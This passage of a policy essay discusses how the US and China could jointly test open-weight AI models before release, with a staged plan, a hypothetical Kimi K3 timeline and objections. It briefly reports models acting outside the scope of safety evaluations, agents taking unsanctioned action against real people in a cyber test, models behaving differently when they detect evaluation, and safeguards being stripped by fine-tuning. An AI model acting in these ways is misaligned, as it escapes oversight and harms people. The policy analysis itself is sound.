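They can discuss that question without negotiating over it. A Chinese expert could explain why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and an American could explain why OpenAI trained gpt-oss to misbehave before publishing it, without either asking the other's government to adopt a rule. The narrow agenda is a minor limitation for now, because the two countries have no common tests on which to base a limit. It would matter more later if experts agreed that a coming model was dangerous but their instructions kept them from recommending anything.

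The governments also disagree about how far the talks should go. Stan reports that Kratsios wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi's call for coordination in Shenzhen implies more than an exchange of views, and 玉渊谭天 wants to bring in more countries, which is close to the global governance Kratsios warned against.

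Kratsios's objection to global governance does not rule out Loke and Casper's first step, a small group of American and Chinese experts. It applies more to their later steps. American officials could describe shared standards as a voluntary technical matter, but red lines that bind American companies would be much harder to reconcile with his position.

The talks could still cover open models as part of a broader discussion of what developers must do before they release a system. Abiri's article in Caixin proposes that the two countries discuss this next, and Bessent's phrase about testing advanced models before release refers to much the same thing. Neither wording singles out Chinese companies or open weights. Pre-release requirements would be one safety topic among several for closed models, but they would cover nearly everything the developer of an open model can control, because the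 developer has little control over the weights once they are public.

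## How a joint arrangement for open models could work

Neither government has said what the dialogue should do about open models, and no expert has set out a complete plan. But the separate proposals from Chinese and American experts fit together as a sequence of five stages.

| Stage | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange of methods | Test procedures; lessons from tests that went wrong | CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory | A procedure that both can run on published weights | Private questions; classified tests |
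| 2. List of dangers | Each side's concerns; cases of misuse | Officials, with security and biology specialists | A short public list in agreed terms | Details of how to carry out an attack |
| 3. Threshold | Both laboratories' results on the same published models | Governments, advised by the laboratories | A level above which a model counts as high-risk | Biology questions and answers |
| 4. Testing before publication | Unpublished weights, or reserved access to the model | The developer and the two laboratories | A private finding, then a public summary | The weights; the method for stripping safeguards |
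| 5. Warning and defence | Test findings; traces of attacks | Governments, developers, hosts and defenders | Alerts, software patches, closed accounts | Unpatched flaws; investigators' sources |

Qi Haotian, a Chinese expert in the long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, makes the case for going in stages. Qi thinks rivals build working trust by repeating small, well-defined tasks, while a comprehensive agreement would require that trust at the outset. If the two sides fell out after the second stage, they would still have a common test procedure and a list.

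### Methods, dangers and a threshold

An exchange of test methods has the widest support. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Tsinghua essays, Xiao Qian proposes joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar suggestion at a Brookings event on 6 October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). His examples were tests for loss of control and tests of models that may behave differently once they recognise an evaluation. He also asked how to build sandboxes (closed-off test environments) that models could not escape.

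Sandboxes would make a good first subject. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations in 2026. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. Any laboratory that tests models' hacking skills runs this risk, and better containment would help both countries without helping either to build a stronger model.

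This stage could fail without anyone noticing, because each side might send officials to present documents that the other has already read. A better measure of progress would be whether both laboratories run the same public test on the same Chinese and American open models, then explain every large difference between their scores.

For the second stage, Kyle Chan of Brookings wants common safety guidelines that limit what models will produce on cyber, chemical and biological subjects. He worries about "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restrictive model in either country. His guidelines suit hosted models better than open ones, because someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Guidelines for open models would have to name what an altered copy can do, such as taking over a company network by itself or guiding a beginner through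 work on a dangerous pathogen.

Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua writer, proposes classifying and assessing risks in shared ways that other countries could also accept. Tsinghua and Brookings have laid some groundwork for this in 14 rounds of talks since 2019, and Xiao and colleagues also mention three reports on AI terminology.

The list should be short. It could start with malicious hacking, which both governments have named as a danger, and biological misuse, which both have shown concern about. If Beijing added political content, or Washington added distillation, it would become a list of complaints. A vague entry would also do harm, as the hacking clause in Huang Li's negative list shows.

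The threshold is harder because it attaches consequences to a number. Loke and Casper imagine shared standards first and red lines later. Zheng Lefeng, writing in the Brookings collection, also wants red lines for high-risk uses. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at the October event that arms control was not a suitable framework, citing the two countries' different views of the risks and the lack of data. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. His objection is a good reason for the threshold to trigger further tests and consultation rather than prohibitions.

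The arithmetic also argues for caution. Suppose the governments called a model high-risk if an altered copy completed a standard simulated attack in at least 20 percent of attempts. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, which looks like 10 percent. With so few attempts, though, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If a model fails all of $n$ independent attempts, testers can rule out, with the same confidence, only success rates above

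$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 26 percent. Testers would need 14 failures to rule out 20 percent and 59 to rule out 5 percent. UK AISI and CAISI allowed K3 up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 59 attempts could use 5.9 billion. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is already precise. That would save some tokens, but an agreement would still have to specify what happens when a model's result is too close to the threshold to tell which side it falls on.

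The governments would also need an easy way to decide which models to test. They could go by size, which anyone can check by counting the parameters in a published file and which China's draft export rules already use. But a size threshold alone would miss a small model that had learned a dangerous skill from a larger one, so the governments could also let security companies and academics nominate smaller models.

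### Testing before the weights are public

Abiri wants the dialogue to turn to developers' duties before release because incident notices help only after something has gone wrong. American policy has moved away from this for Chinese open-weight models, which matter most to a joint arrangement. On 4 August, White House officials told leading AI companies that these models would not have to undergo government safety testing under the administration's new framework, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 观察者网. CAISI can still test Chinese models on its own initiative once their weights are public, as it did with GLM-5.2. But an American negotiator who proposed testing before release would be asking Moonshot to accept something the White House had just chosen not to require.

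To decide whether an open model crosses the threshold, testers should strip its safeguards themselves and measure what the altered model can do. Some critics think testing is pointless for any open model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* sets out their argument that a model may pass with its guardrails on, but attackers will use a copy without them. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The objection is sound for tests that only check whether a model refuses, but it does not apply to tests run with the safeguards removed.

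Developers could object to handing their most valuable file, the model weights, to a foreign government. The weights could instead stay in the developer's country while the foreign testers work on them remotely. But the testers would then be running their questions on machines they did not control, so they would probably hold back their private tests and use public ones such as ExploitBench.

API access may be the only practical route for Chinese models. Under the October draft, sending CAISI the unpublished weights of a model as large as K3 would presumably require an export licence, whereas API access falls outside the controls. The arrangement would also have to be reciprocal. If OpenAI planned another open model, the Shanghai laboratory would expect the same access, and Washington might well refuse.

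### Warnings between governments

The last stage starts when a developer publishes a model despite bad test results, or when someone finds a danger the tests missed. Chan proposes that the two countries share information about people who try to misuse AI: what they did, which prompts they used, how they behaved and who they might be. He also wants a hotline, partly for cases where an attacker makes an attack on one country look as if it came from the other.

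China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) quotes two Tsinghua scholars on practical steps. Sun wants each government to name the departments responsible and clarify which incidents require notice, and Zhou Bo wants clear conditions for when one side should contact the other. For open models, one of those conditions could be a test result above the agreed threshold, so that one government could warn the other before anyone is harmed.

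Imran Khalid's *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) adds duties for companies. Khalid argues that rules about what AI vendors must detect, log and report would do more than screening customers by nationality. His example is a suspected Chinese state-linked group that used Claude in 2025 to spy on about 30 organisations, until Anthropic itself caught the group. The rules would apply to anyone hosting Kimi K3 or DeepSeek for paying customers, but not to a gang running either model on its own machines.

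Sharing names is the most delicate part. Beijing might request information about dissidents by labeling them terrorists, and Washington might hesitate to report a hacking group it suspected of working for the Chinese state. At the October event, Chan suggested "selective sharing", starting with a limited set of incidents and information that is already public. The four hacking groups described by CrowdStrike would be a suitable first case, since they used models from both countries and the outlines of their attacks are known.

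### Eleven days with Kimi K3: a hypothetical case

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and opened it to users on 16 July 2026. Its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* promised the weights by 27 July. Suppose CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had already completed the first three stages and asked Moonshot for early access. Neither happened. The body that tested K3 alongside CAISI that month was British, and it worked without the weights.

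| Date | What the two bodies could have done | What they would have needed from Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| 16–17 July | Copy the weights; reproduce two or three of Moonshot's scores | The file, the correct settings and an engineer to answer questions |
| 18–20 July | Run the agreed hacking and biology tests on the original model | A description of the training data and of Moonshot's own safety tests |
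| 20–23 July | Strip the safeguards, fine-tune the model for misuse and test it again | Permission to alter the model |
| 24 July | Compare results; tell Moonshot and both governments | A named person with the power to delay the release |
| 25–26 July | Test any repaired version; brief network defenders | The repaired weights and the final file's checksum |
| 27 July | Check that the published file is the one they tested | Nothing, because the weights are public |

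Copying the file would have been easy. It is 1.56 terabytes, according to the Taiwanese site TechNews, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can move that much in about 21 minutes. Running the model would have taken 16 H200 chips.

The misuse training is harder to estimate. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 34 chip-hours on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. K3 uses 15 times as many parameters for each token, so the same attack might take roughly 500 chip-hours, or 16 hours on 32 chips. The real figure would be higher, because a model this large is awkward to train even with methods that alter only a small add-on to the weights. Three days would be enough for one serious attempt if the engineers had prepared their software in advance, but a determined attacker could later spend months on the same task.

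Access through the API would have been a poor substitute, because testers would have competed with paying customers for the same machines. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that demand overwhelmed Moonshot's computing capacity within days and the company stopped taking new subscriptions. UK AISI and CAISI published results in seven days, but these covered only hacking and came from a selection of tests. A fuller assessment of GLM-5.2 took CAISI 22 days from the model's release (CAISI, 2026), twice as long as the whole window for K3.

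Politics would also have interfered. On 22 July, in the middle of the misuse training, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Claude. Moonshot might reasonably have responded by cutting off CAISI's access. The Shanghai laboratory would then have had to finish alone, and CAISI would have had to decide whether to believe the results.

If the altered model had reliably taken over defended company networks, a delay would have helped defenders, who could have used K3 through the API to find and repair the weaknesses that made those attacks possible. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks the following month, so asking for a short postponement would not have been outlandish. The delay would still have been expensive, because Moonshot was turning customers away and outside hosts could not serve them until it published the weights. If the Chinese government had wanted a delay, lending Moonshot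 computing capacity for those weeks might have been more persuasive than an order.

A serious biological finding would have left worse choices. No company can filter the training data and retrain the model in a few days, and modest fine-tuning undoes quicker fixes. Moonshot could have kept K3 as a hosted service with filters, published an older or weaker model, or released K3 anyway. Beijing could have stopped the release. Washington could have threatened sanctions and asked American hosts and download sites not to distribute the weights, but it could not have kept them off servers in other countries.

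K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, so a joint team would most likely have allowed its release on schedule, with a warning that its safeguards did not block attacks. Nobody has published results for a version with the safeguards removed and training for misuse added.

### The main objections

Chinese officials have good reason to fear that Washington would use joint standards against Chinese companies. Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's first DeepSeek results as a reason to avoid foreign AI, and he could do the same with a joint score. The two laboratories can make this harder by fixing the tests before a developer finishes its model, running them on both countries' open models and publishing the results together. Then neither could invent a test that only its rival would fail. Khalid thinks the dispute over distillation is the issue most likely to ruin the talks, which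 is a reason to keep it out of the laboratories' work altogether. These measures would not remove the basic imbalance, because the first open model to cross the threshold will probably be Chinese as long as the best American models are closed.

Another worry is that a rival or a criminal could learn something useful from the tests. A method for removing K3's safeguards would help an attacker, and a detailed account of why the model failed at a task would help another developer improve its own. The bodies could publish the score and the general method, give the developer more detail, and share the exact attack steps with nobody. Even so, announcing that an open model has crossed the threshold would help criminals choose which model to download, as well as warning defenders to hurry. If the weights are not yet public, the bodies can keep the finding private until the defenders are ready. Once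 the weights are public, secrecy helps much less, because anyone can run similar tests.

A developer in a third country could ignore the arrangement. Zheng makes this point most fully, arguing that cooperation between China and the United States is necessary but far from sufficient. Nuclear controls worked partly because governments could restrict scarce materials, whereas AI models are easy to copy and companies sell them worldwide. Zheng would take any understandings the two countries reach to the United Nations, which already has a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

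The objection is weaker than it seems for now, because nearly all the leading open models come from the two countries, and Chan notes that the most powerful computing clusters are there too. An agreement between them could delay the spread of a dangerous skill until a third country caught up. It would do less to prevent harmful derivatives, because a programmer in any country can fine-tune a published Chinese model for harm even if the original passed its tests. This is one more reason to test altered copies at the start.

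Voluntary commitments bind nobody, and the American approach makes this problem worse. In August the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of finishing any process, according to 观察者网. Bessent has suggested an independent regulator modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, with companies having a large say in safety reviews. Such a body could at least require its members to submit open models for testing. China could go further with less effort by adding a test report to the registration that MOFCOM's draft already requires before companies publish the largest models.

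Even without these changes, a voluntary scheme would have some effect on companies that want foreign customers, because a bank choosing between two open models might prefer the one that had passed. But the developers most likely to refuse are those with something to hide or no foreign business to lose, and a voluntary scheme could not make them take part.

The hardest objection for Loke and Casper is that testing before release gives up the easy inspection that made open models attractive for cooperation. A checksum partly solves this problem. If the developer gives both laboratories the checksum of the final file, anyone can later confirm that the released model is the one the laboratories tested. Independent researchers can then repeat the tests, so a laboratory that hid a bad result would risk exposure within weeks.

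That check comes too late to stop the release, and it works only if the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. It also doesn't cover models that the developer never publishes. The two governments would accept a short period of limited trust, followed by a public audit. This is weaker than the verification Loke and Casper describe, but far stronger than anything the two countries have for closed models.

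### Measures that do not depend on stopping a release

Joe Khawam, a Lawfare contributor, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints (Khawam (2026), *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The same is true of domestic rules. Once a model's weights are released, controls are useful only at the points an attacker still has to pass through.

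| Measure | Helps most against | Who must act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on download sites | Casual misuse of altered models | Hugging Face and its Chinese counterparts | Copies on other sites and private servers |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Criminals running the largest models | Companies that rent out chips or host models | Small models on home computers; lax providers abroad |
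| Early access for defenders | Hacking | Developers, software companies, government cyber agencies | Organisations that patch slowly |
| Screening of DNA orders | Biological weapons | DNA suppliers and their regulators | Suppliers that do not screen; split orders |

Regulating download sites would be the easiest option and probably the least effective. Hugging Face hosts thousands of stripped models, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can Open-Weight Models Ever Be Safe*. It could refuse to host those made from high-risk models and share their checksums so that other sites could block the same files. But an uploader could get around the block by changing a single number in the file, which would change its checksum. These measures would still make stripped models harder for an impulsive teenager to find, but would hardly hinder a ransomware gang.

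Checks by cloud providers could do more, because few criminals own the machines needed to run a model like K3. A provider could verify the identity of anyone renting a large cluster and keep records for investigators, much as banks do, without inspecting what the customer runs. Companies that sell access to a hosted model could also look for signs that customers are using it for attacks. If only American providers did this, attackers would move to Chinese ones, so the two countries would need matching rules for these checks to work.

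Early access for defenders is best suited to the risk of hacking. UK AISI, quoted by Clark, says that cyber defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's most advanced skills reach people without the same safeguards. A developer can lengthen that window by letting software companies and network defenders use a new model through its API for a few weeks before publishing the weights. China and the United States would not have to give each other's defenders access, because they run much of the same software and both become safer when one reports a flaw and the supplier fixes it. However, intelligence agencies may prefer to keep some flaws for their own use, and a patch doesn't protect a hospital that fails to install it.

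To prevent biological weapons, it is better to screen orders for genetic material than to restrict AI models. Suppliers can do the kind of screening Michael O'Hanlon favours by comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checking whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. They can do this whichever country's model the customer consulted, and even if the customer used a textbook. But an attacker might divide an order among several suppliers or choose one that doesn't screen, and design tools may produce dangerous sequences unlike any on the list. A common list and shared notices of refused orders would close some of these gaps without requiring either country to restrict its AI companies.

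*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) instead urges Washington to make safer open models a national priority. Such models would help hospitals and start-ups that now have to choose among Chinese ones, but they would do little to reduce misuse, since an attacker can still download a more dangerous model.

Either government could begin any of these measures without waiting for the other, and most would be worth having even if the dialogue collapsed. But they work better with advance notice of what a new model can do. A bank could learn from tests run before the weights are released which systems the model can break into, and a DNA supplier could learn whether models can now be used to find ways around its screening.
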